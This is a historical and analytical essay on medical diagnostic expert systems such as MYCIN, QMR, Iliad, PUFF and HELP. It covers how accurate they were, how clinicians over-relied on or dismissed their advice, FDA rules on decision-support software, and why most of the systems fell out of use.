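De Dombal's team in Leeds tried to measure this problem. *Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis* describes how the researchers compared their own histories and examinations of patients with abdominal pain, and found that they differed as much as earlier work had led them to fear. Once they agreed on definitions for the findings, the variation fell quickly. In a series of 552 patients, they calculated that faulty data could have caused a wrong computer diagnosis in at most 4.7%, or about 26 people.

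This suggests that agreed definitions can keep such errors fairly rare. But the variation fell among the doctors who had written them. Doctors elsewhere would have to learn the definitions first, and the program did much worse in other hospitals.

With a broad program such as QMR, the doctor also has to translate the patient's story into the program's vocabulary. Two physicians in Calgary, who knew QMR but were not experts in it, separately entered findings for the same 154 patients. QMR listed the correct diagnosis among its first five suggestions for 62 patients when one physician entered the findings and for 56 when the other did. That difference could easily be due to chance, but for at least six patients, whether the correct diagnosis made the top five depended on who had entered the findings.

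ISABEL, a British website that suggests diagnoses for sick children, lets doctors describe the patient in their own words. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (Ramnarayan, Roberts et al., 2006), doctors and students read case descriptions of 150 to 200 words and typed in the features they considered important. People who read the same description typed different summaries, so they got different suggestions. In an earlier evaluation, one of the developers had entered the findings, and ISABEL's suggestions included the final diagnosis in 95% of cases. The rate may be lower for ordinary users, who don't know which words work best.

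Menus avoid this variation but can prevent a doctor from entering something important. *Evaluating the Prototype of a Clinical Decision Support System in Primary Care* reports that family doctors could not find some symptoms, drugs and examination findings in a program's drop-down menus. Some doctors typed them into a field labelled "Notes", including one patient's weight loss, but the program did not use that field when it searched for diagnoses, so it worked from an incomplete description of the patient. Doctors also searched for laboratory values under common abbreviations such as TSH and found nothing.

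### The "Greek Oracle"

It seems unwise to let a program take over the diagnosis when it receives only a partial description of the patient. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) makes this argument against the oracle model, in which a doctor who can't make a diagnosis hands the case to the program, answers its questions and waits for a verdict. Many developers, including those of INTERNIST-1, had expected doctors to use their programs this way. MYCIN also followed the pattern of a specialist consultation because, as *Major Lessons from This Work* explains, its builders wanted to mirror doctors' routine dealings with consultants.

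Miller and Masarie objected that a doctor knows far more about a patient than anyone can enter into a program. A doctor who has talked to the patient knows how ill they look, how reliable their account seems and which complaint worries them most. A human consultant can find this out at the bedside, but a program has only the entries. If the doctor becomes passive, nobody applies the missing knowledge to the program's answer.

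They wanted the doctor to stay in charge and use the program as a set of tools. QMR worked this way. A doctor could ask it for a ranked list of diagnoses, but could also look up the profile of one disease, compare two diseases, or ask which findings counted against a diagnosis they already had in mind. The doctor would follow up the useful suggestions and discard the rest.

This is a sensible way to use a program that lists the wrong disease first in many cases. It also means that the doctor, rather than the program, must meet much of the selection condition by recognising which suggestions are good. That may be difficult for a doctor who consults the program because the case is baffling.

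### Diagnoses gained and lost

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested how well people enter data into diagnostic programs and act on the advice. They recruited 216 participants at three American academic medical centres that had not helped develop the programs. Equal numbers were faculty physicians, senior residents and final-year medical students. Each participant worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients. For each case they wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses, consulted either QMR or Iliad, and then wrote a new list.

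The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards. Students gained more than residents or faculty did, and QMR helped more than Iliad. The overall improvement of 5.9 percentage points combines two larger changes:

| Change after consulting the program | Number of cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis added to the list | 232 | 12.0% |
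| Correct diagnosis dropped from the list | 117 | 6.0% |
| Net gain | 115 | 5.9% |

Participants lost one correct diagnosis they had already thought of for every two they gained. Miller and Masarie expected the doctor to filter out the program's bad suggestions, but in these 117 cases the participants discarded the right answer.

The programs did not necessarily cause all of these changes. Every participant saw each case twice, and no comparison group reconsidered the cases without a computer. Some people might have added or dropped the same diagnoses on a second look. The cases were also deliberately difficult, so the balance of gains and losses could be different on an ordinary ward.

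Ramnarayan and colleagues dealt with the second-look problem by hiding the case description before they showed ISABEL's suggestions. They also measured how often people left out a diagnosis that two consultants considered important for the child's care, which is closer to a measure of safety. Each of the 76 participants had up to 12 cases. The average number of cases with such an omission fell from 5.5 to 5.0 per person, which was a real improvement but left about nine-tenths of those cases with an omission. Experienced doctors benefited about as much as students. ISABEL's suggestions reminded people of at least one important diagnosis in about one case in eight, and using the system usually took about an extra minute.

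### When the computer misreads a heart tracing

In these studies, people had to choose from a list. Many electrocardiogram machines instead print an interpretation on the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The doctor sees both, so this is a good test of whether people catch a program's mistakes when they can see the evidence.

*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reports a randomised crossover trial in which 30 internal medicine residents read electrocardiograms with and without a computer's interpretation. The researchers scored the residents' findings against an expert standard. When the computer was right, seeing its interpretation raised the residents' accuracy from 53.1% to 68.1%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 56.7% to 48.3%, though this fall could have been due to chance. There was stronger evidence that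 the computer's mistakes influenced the residents, who agreed with those mistakes 67.7% of the time when they saw the interpretation and 34.6% of the time when they did not.

The residents' average accuracy rose from 48.9% to 55.4% with the computer. If the separate effects are taken at face value, a correct reading raises accuracy by 15 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 8.4. The computer would then improve average accuracy as long as more than about 36% of its readings were correct, although doctors would presumably stop trusting a program that was wrong so often. The average gain is a good reason to use such a program, but it does not protect a patient whose reading is wrong.

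*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) similarly found that when the computer offered a single diagnosis, people became more accurate if it was correct and substantially less accurate if it was wrong. People's confidence in an interpretation was a poor guide to whether it was right, so asking doctors to check the computer only when they feel unsure would miss many errors.

A wrong computer reading can also influence treatment without changing how the doctor interprets the tracing. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, randomly assigned residents to see an electrocardiogram with or without a mistaken computer interpretation. The two groups interpreted the tracing similarly, but 30% of those who saw the mistake recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the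 others. The study used only one tracing, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other cases. It suggests that researchers who measure only doctors' interpretations will underestimate the harm.

Such mistakes have reached patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the records of 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose computer readings indicated one of these two heart-rhythm disorders. The readings were wrong for 89 of them. The doctors' review prevented most of the possible harm, but they corrected 53 of the errors and left 36 uncorrected, and 12 patients, about 13% of those with a wrong reading, received anticoagulants they did not need. These drugs help prevent strokes in people who have the disorders, but they can cause serious bleeding.

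### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Doctors can also pay too little attention to a program. Many hospital systems show an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the available studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90%. Hospitals differ so much that neither average predicts the rate at a particular one.

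Overriding an alert is often the right decision. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may already have planned a blood test to watch for trouble. Doctors may also override an alert while following its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reason they gave was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33%, followed by adjusting the dose as recommended, at 27.1%. If they did what they said, they followed the advice in about 60% of the overrides. But busy doctors might have picked whichever reason let them close the alert fastest.

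Doctors may stop distinguishing between alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose that 10 of 100 alerts matter and a doctor overrides 90. If the doctor reads each alert carefully, the 10 the doctor accepts could be exactly the important ones. If the doctor overrides alerts without reading them, about nine of the 10 important ones will be lost. The override rate is 90% in both cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues found estimates of inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%, so researchers don't yet know which case is closer to what happens in most hospitals.

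There is less evidence about how alerts affect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. Alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed, but the studies did not show that they reduced harmful interactions. The data were compatible with anything from 44% lower odds of harm to 34% higher odds. This range is too wide to conclude that alerts are useless, but it means that showing a doctor a medically correct warning is poor evidence that the patient is safer.

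Doctors learn to dismiss a program's warnings when many are unnecessary, but when its answers are mostly correct, they have reason to accept the next one without much checking. Improving the program's accuracy helps with the first problem but may worsen the second.

### Changing the ward to fit the program

The trials treat the program as finished and measure what happens when doctors use it. Sociologists who watched people build and use these systems thought the trials left out much of the work that made the systems succeed.

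Marc Berg, a Dutch sociologist, studied three decision tools in *Rationalizing Medical Work*: de Dombal's abdominal pain program, a program for patients with chest pain, and a research protocol. Spinuzzi (2005) explains in *Reading :: Rationalizing Medical Work* that Berg wanted to know why such tools look good on paper but can give wildly inaccurate diagnoses outside their special area. Part of his answer was that hospitals had to change to suit the tools. In *On Distribution, Drift and the Electronic Medical Record*, Berg writes that formal tools work on limited kinds of input and contain a model of the workplace. If doctors on a ward examine patients in their own ways and use their own terms, the ward doesn't match the model, and staff have to standardise their work before the tool can function.

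Berg wanted to show what doctors gain and lose when a tool changes their work. A doctor who must record the same findings for every patient will overlook fewer of them, but may spend less time on an unusual complaint that the form has no space for.

The Leeds results fit this account well. The structured form accounted for about half of the improvement in the eight-hospital trial, and the gains that de Dombal and colleagues had seen earlier faded once their trial closed. But adding the computer to the form improved results further, so the reorganisation explains only part of the improvement.

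Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who spent years observing AI laboratories, argued in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) that knowledge engineers treated expertise as facts and rules that an expert could state in an interview. They paid little attention to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't easily put into words, or to the difference between what experts say they do and what they actually do. For example, an experienced nurse may sense that a child is seriously ill before being able to say why, and an interview is unlikely to turn that sense into a rule.

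The Leeds program's weaker results with clinicians' estimates support Forsythe's argument, because the estimates did not match what happened to patients. But MYCIN matched or beat specialists in the meningitis study without experts' tacit knowledge, which suggests that stated rules can be enough for some tasks.

In *Artificial Experts* (1990), the British sociologist Harry Collins argued that machines appear more capable than they are because people constantly repair the machines' shortcomings without noticing. For example, someone who converts a height of 5 feet 9 inches on a calculator gets 175.26 centimetres but reports 175, because they know that nobody measures height to a tenth of a millimetre. In the meningitis study, someone had already decided which details to include in the written summaries. The study therefore compared MYCIN and the specialists only on the part of the job that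 remained after a person had used judgement to describe the patient.

In the Swedish study, doctors corrected about 60% of the machine's false diagnoses, which gives a rough idea of how reliably people repair a machine's mistakes. This figure counts only corrections that appeared in the records, so it leaves out the unnoticed repairs that interested Collins most. Still, the 36 uncorrected errors show that repairs are unreliable even when doctors have the original tracing. Collins's argument also implies that it is risky to remove the doctor from a system that has performed well, because nobody may know how many of its mistakes the doctor had been fixing.

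### How US law relies on the doctor's review

Under American law, a doctor's ability to check a program is a reason to regulate it less. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that meets the definition is subject to oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can include clearance or approval before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation of the exclusion. It corrects a version issued earlier that month. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the earlier version had replaced guidance from 2022.

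To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

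The fourth criterion depends directly on the use condition. So that a professional can review a recommendation, FDA (2026) advises developers to explain in plain language what data the software needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. If it relies on a guideline, the developer can give the guideline's date or version, which would help a doctor notice outdated advice.

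The FDA recognises that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when they are in a hurry, and calls this automation bias. It therefore considers the fourth criterion unmet when software is meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions. A program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, remains a device. The National Law Review points out that many health care settings could count as time-critical, so developers still face some uncertainty.

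Drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts can qualify for the exclusion, but software that interprets electrocardiogram tracings can't because it fails the first criterion. A program that advises patients directly is also a device, so the exclusion would not cover an app that tells someone with a headache to rest at home.

The FDA would probably enforce device requirements for some uses of a modern MYCIN but not others. The third criterion normally requires software to offer options rather than a specific directive. But the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Advice on suspected meningitis, however, would very likely count as time-critical.

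The exclusion lets a hospital correct an outdated reminder without treating the correction as a change to a medical device, and doctors remain responsible for the decision either way. Exclusion does not mean that the software is safe, but it rests on the assumption that showing doctors the basis for a recommendation will keep them from relying on it too heavily. The electrocardiogram trials give reason to doubt this. The residents had the whole tracing and no patient waiting, yet they agreed with the computer's mistakes about twice as often when they were shown those mistakes as when they were not. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product can meet it even if few doctors ever open the explanation.

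## Why MYCIN, QMR and others fell out of use

By the late 1980s, hardly any doctors used the best-known expert systems, so they had little opportunity to rely on them too heavily. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that "few, if any" programs had an active role in advising physicians. The people who built and ran the programs mostly gave reasons other than dangerous advice. This matters because the safety argument would be much weaker if doctors had stopped using the programs because their advice was dangerous.

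### MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN's builders had meant from the start to test it on hospital wards, but they stopped developing it in 1978 without doing so. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives their reasons, some of which concerned the team. The program needed rules for more kinds of infection just as its two infectious disease specialists, Axline and Yu, were leaving Stanford. Funding was hard to get for extending a knowledge base that was already large and competent. The researchers had also found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on them in a new program.

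MYCIN's developers wrote that the program worked and that a clinical test would have taken little extra effort, but they held back because they expected doctors to reject it. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, regardless of what the audits found. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions (about 50 in Fred Braun's case). Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The doctor also couldn't enter an important fact until the program asked for it.

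MYCIN ran on a shared research computer called SUMEX, which paused between questions when it was busy, so a consultation could last 30 minutes or an hour. The team considered linking SUMEX to the laboratory computers but lacked the resources, and a research machine would not have been reliable enough for doctors. Giving a program of MYCIN's size its own computer was unrealistic at the time.

MYCIN's builders did not include inaccurate advice among these reasons. They had an interest in leaving it out, and MYCIN had fallen short of their original target of 90% approval by experts. But in the blinded meningitis study it did at least as well as Stanford's specialists, which supports their account. A more serious weakness is that the account rests on a prediction of how ward doctors would respond, since the builders never offered them MYCIN.

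The team's next program, ONCOCIN, partly tested the prediction. This time the researchers began by studying how information moved through the cancer clinic. They replaced most of the typing with a 21-key pad, let doctors enter findings in any order, and designed the session to replace existing paperwork. Thirty minutes of training was enough, and the clinic put the program into use. Convenience probably helped, but ONCOCIN also worked from written protocols, and oncologists had helped design it.

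MYCIN's builders also thought doctors had rejected earlier statistical programs largely because they could not explain their advice. In a survey the builders began in 1980, doctors rated the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement for such a program. MYCIN could already explain its advice, but its builders still didn't expect doctors to use the program.

### QMR on the market

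INTERNIST-1 had the same practical problems as MYCIN. A case took 60 to 90 minutes, according to Miller, and only people with an account on SUMEX could run one. QMR ran on a personal computer and answered many questions within seconds. In 1990 Fred Masarie, one of its programmers, left the University of Pittsburgh to start a company that would sell it. A year or two later First Databank, a drug-information company owned by the Hearst Corporation, bought the business. *Software Reviews* (1997) lists version 3.7 at $495 and rates it "Marginal to good".

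*Are Medical Decision Support Systems Helpful?* (Alper, 2006) describes QMR's decline at First Databank, which had brought in Alper, a practising internist, to supervise the people maintaining the program's knowledge base. At its peak, QMR had several hundred physician subscribers. First Databank's president hoped to connect it to electronic medical records so that it could generate diagnoses without anyone typing in the findings, but electronic records spread more slowly than he expected. By the time Alper arrived, sales had fallen, and the company was unwilling to spend enough to keep the program up to date. It issued the last update in 2001.

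Although the program was faster, doctors still had to enter each patient's findings, and Alper thought it took up to six months to become skilled at the more sophisticated functions. When the team taught QMR at meetings of the American College of Physicians, Miller had seen that even highly capable doctors could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture. They needed to work on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that sales faltered because buyers did not get enough of this training, but offers this only as a hypothesis.

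A few doctors made QMR work in their practices. One had patients fill in questionnaires in the waiting room, and another built QMR into electronic record software he had written himself. Both found ways to make data entry easier, which suggests that data entry was a major obstacle for everyone else. However, Alper calls these users "true believers", so their enthusiasm may explain their success as much as their methods do.

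Upkeep also became more expensive once QMR was a product, because a company had to pay people to write disease profiles, which students and junior doctors at the university had done for free. Alper thought QMR was the program most likely to find the right diagnosis if the disease was on its list, but its competitors listed more diseases. QMR had just over 600 and Iliad about 1,500, although the two teams may have counted differently. At three weeks of reading per profile, adding 900 diseases would take one person more than 50 years. If 500 doctors had paid $495 every year, First Databank would have received $247,500 a year to cover new profiles, revisions to old ones, programming and customer support.

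Falling sales and poor upkeep probably made each other worse. With fewer buyers, there was less money to add diseases, and a program that covered fewer diseases than its rivals was harder to sell. Alper also recalls that some of the program's faults went unfixed. For a doctor who kept using the 2001 version, the currency condition, that the program's knowledge be up to date, was less likely to hold each year.

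### How Iliad lost its place

Homer Warner, who had led the 1961 heart disease project, later developed Iliad at the University of Utah. Specialists from about 15 fields were paid $50 an hour for regular one-hour sessions in which they helped turn their knowledge into a Bayesian program for internal medicine. Medical students had to use it at the bedside during their 12 weeks on the medical wards.

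In *Founder of the HELP System and the Utah Medical Informatics Program*, a 2005 interview, Warner (2015) recalls how Iliad fell out of use. Warner retired and went to Europe on a church mission, and the chairman of medicine who had asked for a teaching program retired too. The next chairman did not know Iliad existed, and the medical school dropped it. The company that sold Iliad passed the marketing rights to a large publisher, and nobody maintained the program after that.

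At the time of the interview, Warner was still showing Iliad to students in an elective course, and he says they asked why the school wasn't using it. His answer was that such a program needs someone whose career depends on it, while academic doctors advance mainly by publishing. Warner created Iliad, so he was not neutral, but he gives a specific cause unrelated to the program's advice.

The developers had expected wider use. In the mid-1990s, Iliad's entry in *Artificial Intelligence Systems in Routine Clinical Use*, an online register, predicted that the system would become widely used in doctors' offices and clinics in the coming years.

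### The Leeds program and other hospital systems

It is harder to say when and why British hospitals gave up the Leeds program for abdominal pain. By the end of 1989, the eight-hospital trial had favoured the program, but Sutton had found it less accurate than doctors in Scotland. Sutton's finding gave hospitals a good reason to drop the program, but it doesn't show that any did so for that reason. A hospital could also have kept much of the benefit by using only the structured form, without having to run the computer or train doctors to use it.

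The register lists a different Leeds program, which advised on care after surgery, but not de Dombal's. This is weak evidence that the abdominal pain program was no longer in routine use by the mid-1990s. Many entries are in developers' own words, so a working system could be missing because nobody sent in a description.

For some other hospital systems, the register gives dates and reasons:

| System | Purpose | Period of use | Reason for stopping |
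|---|---|---|---|
| ACORN, London | Deciding which emergency patients with chest pain needed coronary care | 1987 to 1990 | None given |
| PEIRS, Sydney | Commenting on laboratory results | 1991 to 1994 | New hospital information system |
| Epileptologists' Assistant, Dallas | Drafting notes for routine epilepsy visits | 1989 to 1995 | Hard to connect to the hospital's information system; clinic reorganised |
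| PHOENIX, Chicago | Choosing the right scan or X-ray | A two-year trial, over by 1995 | Some of its knowledge was out of date |

The hospital stopped using the Dallas program even though the developers had good results with it. A nurse used the program to question the patient and prepare a draft note, which the doctor reviewed. Doctors spent an average of 7.4 minutes with each patient instead of 21.4. The nurse spent about 15 minutes, so total staff time rose slightly, but the developers estimated that the cost fell by 40% because nurses earned less. They also scored the program's notes higher than the doctors' handwritten ones and reported informally that the staff liked it.

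A system can fall largely out of use before anyone switches it off, because people can easily overestimate how much it is used. ACORN's 15 users said they consulted it in 77% of suitable cases, but patients' records contained clear evidence of this in only 23%. With about 750 suitable cases a year, ACORN may have been used anywhere from 175 to 580 times a year.

### Was the advice too poor?

In their 1987 assessment, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits blamed the programs' technical limits, such as rules that interacted unpredictably. They concluded that researchers had to solve "major intellectual and technical problems" before building truly reliable consulting programs.

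INTERNIST-1 directly supports this explanation, since its own developers judged it too unreliable for clinical use. The explanation is less convincing as a general account, because it explains why doctors should not have relied on the programs, but they may have ignored them for other reasons. If accuracy had been the main obstacle, the most accurate programs should have come into use. *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* (Alder, Michel and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 25 programs for diagnosing joint and related diseases. In published tests, the programs diagnosed between 43.1% and 99.9% of cases correctly. Yet only one team reported using its program in a clinic, and the review found no article on how well any of the programs worked in routine practice.

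Those scores may overstate how well the programs worked, since researchers had tested only three of them in settings independent of the developers. A program that scored 99.9% on its developers' cases might do much worse elsewhere, as the Leeds program did.

Whether a program is accurate enough to be worth using also depends on how much of a doctor's time it takes, which can differ between hospitals. In the study by Friedman and colleagues, consulting QMR or Iliad produced a net gain of about six correct diagnoses per 100 difficult cases, or one for every 17 consultations. If each consultation took 20 minutes, a doctor would spend nearly six hours for each extra correct diagnosis. If the program took its findings from an electronic record and needed only a minute of the doctor's attention, each extra correct diagnosis would take 17 minutes.

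### Missing records or missing connections

Several accounts suggest that data entry held these programs back. Alder and colleagues cite two teams that considered data entry the most limiting factor. It was also central to the failures that MYCIN's builders feared and to those Alper witnessed.

These programs lacked a reliable connection to patient records, and someone with the money and authority to maintain it. A common explanation for their decline is a lack of electronic records, which fits QMR but not all the other cases. The laboratory results that MYCIN needed were already on computers at Stanford, but MYCIN had no link to them. PEIRS and the Dallas program stopped partly because they could not easily work with their hospitals' information systems.

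PHOENIX is the clearest case of a program that ended because of upkeep, since its operators took it offline when its knowledge became outdated. MYCIN and Iliad were neglected only after the projects had lost their people or their backing. The burden of upkeep therefore better explains why nobody revived these programs than why they declined.

### Professional pride and fear of lawsuits

Another explanation is that doctors were protecting their authority. Andrew Lea, a physician and historian, examines this conflict in *Digitizing Diagnosis* (2023). Cummings's review of the book in *Don't Mind Me* (2024) describes how doctors objected to the idea that a questionnaire or program could replace their judgement and their intuitive connection with patients. Lea also asks how doctors could fully understand a system that many people had built over many years, or trust it in matters of life and death.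 *Computerizing Diagnosis*, a research project summary from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, also connects the debates to physicians' authority and identity.

Doctors' resistance to these programs is well documented as a matter of opinion, but it is harder to show that it ended any particular program. Lea (2023) reports, in the book extract *Andrew Lea's "Digitizing Diagnosis"*, that pioneers of medical computing, whose programs doctors were declining to use, often complained of doctors' "computer allergy". Alder and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers and developers, rather than medical staff themselves, named lack of acceptance by medical staff as the main problem.

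Doctors' behaviour was more mixed. Hundreds paid for QMR, and doctors in Dallas gladly gave up routine work to have more time for difficult patients. MYCIN's builders thought that doctors felt no need for advice on antibiotics, but that doesn't mean doctors felt threatened by a computer.

Fear of legal liability is the least supported explanation in these cases. MYCIN's builders do not mention it among their reasons, and neither do Miller, Alper or Warner in explaining what happened to QMR and Iliad. Miller knew about the issue, having co-written a 1985 article on the ethical and legal questions raised by medical programs. Liability may still have played some part, since a hospital's lawyers could have discouraged a purchase without anyone publishing the fact. But establishing it as a cause would require evidence from a particular hospital or company.

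### What disuse reveals about safety

Most of the stated reasons concern time, money, staff and computer connections, so we can infer little about the safety of a program's advice from the fact that it fell out of use. Whether or not its advice was safe, a program could have survived because it was quick and well integrated with other computer systems, or disappeared because its main supporter retired. PHOENIX is an exception because it did not meet the condition of being up to date, and withdrawing it protected patients from outdated advice.

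The practical obstacles have some bearing on safety. A doctor who has to retype laboratory results can mistype one, and a doctor who has already answered 40 questions may hurry through the last ten. Either could cause the use condition to fail even if the program's rules were sound.

Disuse also left very little evidence about harm. MYCIN was never used to treat patients, so its lack of recorded injuries does not show that it was safe. ACORN had perhaps 525 uses in three years, on the lower estimate. Even if someone had followed up every one of those patients and found no serious harm, the result would not have been very reassuring, because a program that seriously harmed one patient in 175 would still have about a 5% chance of harming none in 525. QMR had many more users, but the company that sold it to doctors on diskettes had no automatic way of learning what happened to their patients.

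Shelving a program can also harm patients. If MYCIN would have prevented some of the prescribing errors that prompted its development, then patients suffered avoidable harm because nobody put it into service. Without a trial on the wards, nobody can say whether MYCIN would have protected more patients than its own mistakes would have hurt.

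## Systems that stayed in use

Some expert systems became part of everyday care, a few for decades. One of the first was PUFF, the program for reading lung-function tests. It used MYCIN's inference engine with different rules. MYCIN's builders expected doctors to refuse to do the typing it required, but PUFF required none of that typing.

### Reading lung tests and heart tracings

At Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, laboratory equipment measured how much air a patient's lungs held, how fast the patient could blow it out, and how well oxygen passed into the blood. A specialist then dictated an interpretation. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) explain in *PUFF* that specialists phrased these interpretations in much the same way for each patient, so a program could assemble them from standard statements. One rule, for example, reports moderate airway obstruction if the flow in the middle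 of a breath out is 35% to 45% of the predicted value and the total volume breathed out is above 80% of its predicted value.

The researchers developed PUFF on SUMEX, the shared computer that had slowed MYCIN down, then rewrote it for the hospital's own minicomputer. The laboratory's measurements were already in a computer, so PUFF could read them without anyone having to answer questions. From 1979 it interpreted about ten patients' tests a day. A specialist checked each report on the screen and accepted about 85% of them unchanged. Most of the others needed only a sentence comparing the results with an earlier visit, because PUFF had no record of previous visits.

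The team refined PUFF's rules on 107 old cases, froze them, and then tested the program on 144 new ones. PUFF agreed with the specialist who had helped write its rules on 96% of diagnoses and with a doctor from another medical center on 89%. The two doctors agreed with each other on 92%. The measure was generous because it counted a rating of "mild" and a rating of "moderate" as agreement, though not "normal" and "mild".

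PUFF diagnosed 52 patients with a diffusion defect, meaning that gases pass poorly between the lungs and the blood. Its own specialist diagnosed 53, but the outside doctor diagnosed only 35. The program had apparently reproduced its specialist's diagnostic threshold. The comparison measured agreement rather than error or harm, so it could not show whose threshold was better for patients.

PUFF had some of the maintenance problems of larger systems. Changing one rule sometimes affected others unexpectedly, and the research and hospital versions became incompatible, which made it hard to carry changes from one to the other. But Aikins and colleagues write that the program was accepted because it was accurate, saved the specialists time and gave them enough explanation to spot mistakes. Programs still interpret lung function tests. Huang, Henriquez and colleagues (2024), in *Development and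 evaluation of a computerized algorithm*, report that theirs agreed with clinicians on about 90% of tests.

Electrocardiogram programs are used in a similar way in hospitals. A traditional program measures the waves and intervals in the tracing and applies written criteria to choose statements from a fixed list. The manufacturer maintains the criteria. A doctor reads the tracing along with the printed interpretation, but a wrong interpretation can still mislead the doctor.

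In the Swedish study of heart-rhythm disorders, 9% of the computer readings that indicated one of the disorders in ordinary practice were wrong. This figure doesn't include disorders that the machines missed. A manufacturer could lower the error rate by having the program report only the clearest cases, but the program would then miss more patients who needed treatment.

### A program that acts by itself

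With PUFF and the electrocardiogram programs, a doctor can reject the output before treating the patient. SmartCare, a ventilator program made by the German company Dräger, changes treatment without prior approval. It follows written rules to adjust the pressure that helps a patient breathe, based on sensor readings of breathing rate, the volume of each breath and the carbon dioxide breathed out. It is meant to reduce this support as the patient recovers. When the patient is managing with little support, the program suggests that staff consider taking the patient off the ventilator, and they make that decision.

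This division of work reduces the danger of a poor choice. The program can change the pressure only within set limits, and the sensors soon show how the patient is responding, so it can reverse an unsuitable change. MYCIN had no such feedback after it recommended a drug. A mistake in removing the ventilator is much more dangerous, and that step still needs a person.

However, nobody reviews the data before each adjustment. If a sensor gives a false but plausible reading, the program may adjust the pressure wrongly until a nurse or an alarm detects the problem. Taking data from instruments avoids typing errors, but the use condition still requires accurate readings.

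### HELP at LDS Hospital

The idea for HELP came from a case in which a nurse could not interpret a computer's warning light. In the late 1960s, a computer at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City monitored patients who had just had open-heart surgery, and turned on a yellow light when a measurement showed an abnormal trend. One day Homer Warner, one of the system's builders, saw a yellow light on and found the nurse taking the patient's blood pressure with a cuff, although a catheter in the other arm was already measuring it. Warner and the surgeons reviewed the data, realised that the patient was developing cardiac tamponade, in which fluid presses on the heart, and took the patient back to the operating room. *The HELP Hospital Information System* (Gardner, Pryor and Warner, 1999) describes how this gave them the idea of storing such reasoning in the computer, so that it could recognise the same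 pattern in another patient.

HELP combined a hospital record system with a knowledge base in which each entry contained some logic and a message. When new data arrived, the system ran the logic that used them. For example, it sent an alert to the nurse's pager when a patient's blood potassium level was 6.2. Nobody had to decide to consult the program, a large advantage over MYCIN and over ACORN, the London chest-pain program whose users often forgot to run it or chose not to.

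Most of HELP's data came from the laboratory, bedside monitors and nurses. On a typical day staff logged on more than 12,000 times, and nearly 60% of these sessions lasted three minutes or less. Nurses accounted for 47% of all sessions and physicians for 11%, because physicians mostly read information that others had entered. By 1998, HELP was running in nine hospitals owned by LDS Hospital's parent organisation and in five others, with over 3,900 beds in total.

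HELP's evaluations measured patient outcomes. After the system began reminding doctors to give antibiotics around the time of surgery, the share of suitable patients who got them properly rose from 40% to 58%, and wound infections fell from 1.8% to 0.9% of patients. The hospital later printed the reminders on the surgical schedule, and compliance reached 99.1% by 1994. The advice was much the same, so where it appeared may have mattered more than its content. These are comparisons over time, so other improvements in care could explain part of the gains.

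The antibiotic assistant, tested in an intensive care unit with results published in 1998, came closest to doing what MYCIN was designed to do. Relias Media's *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Anti-Infective* describes how it used patients' records, laboratory results and allergies. Doctors ordered the drugs themselves and did not have to follow its advice. According to Gardner and colleagues, doctors using it ordered fewer drugs to which patients had reported allergies, fewer excessive doses, and fewer drugs that laboratory tests had shown would not work. Harmful reactions and costs also fell.

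This is good evidence that authored knowledge can improve drug selection when the program already has the patient's data. The program reduced these errors but did not eliminate them, so it does not guarantee safety. The trial also compared its patients with earlier patients in the same unit, so its results are open to the same doubt as the surgical figures.

HELP also searched patients' records for signs that a drug had harmed them. It helped the hospital find 731 adverse drug events, all verified by staff, in a period when staff reported nine by the usual methods. Relying on voluntary reports would have undercounted these events by a factor of about 80.

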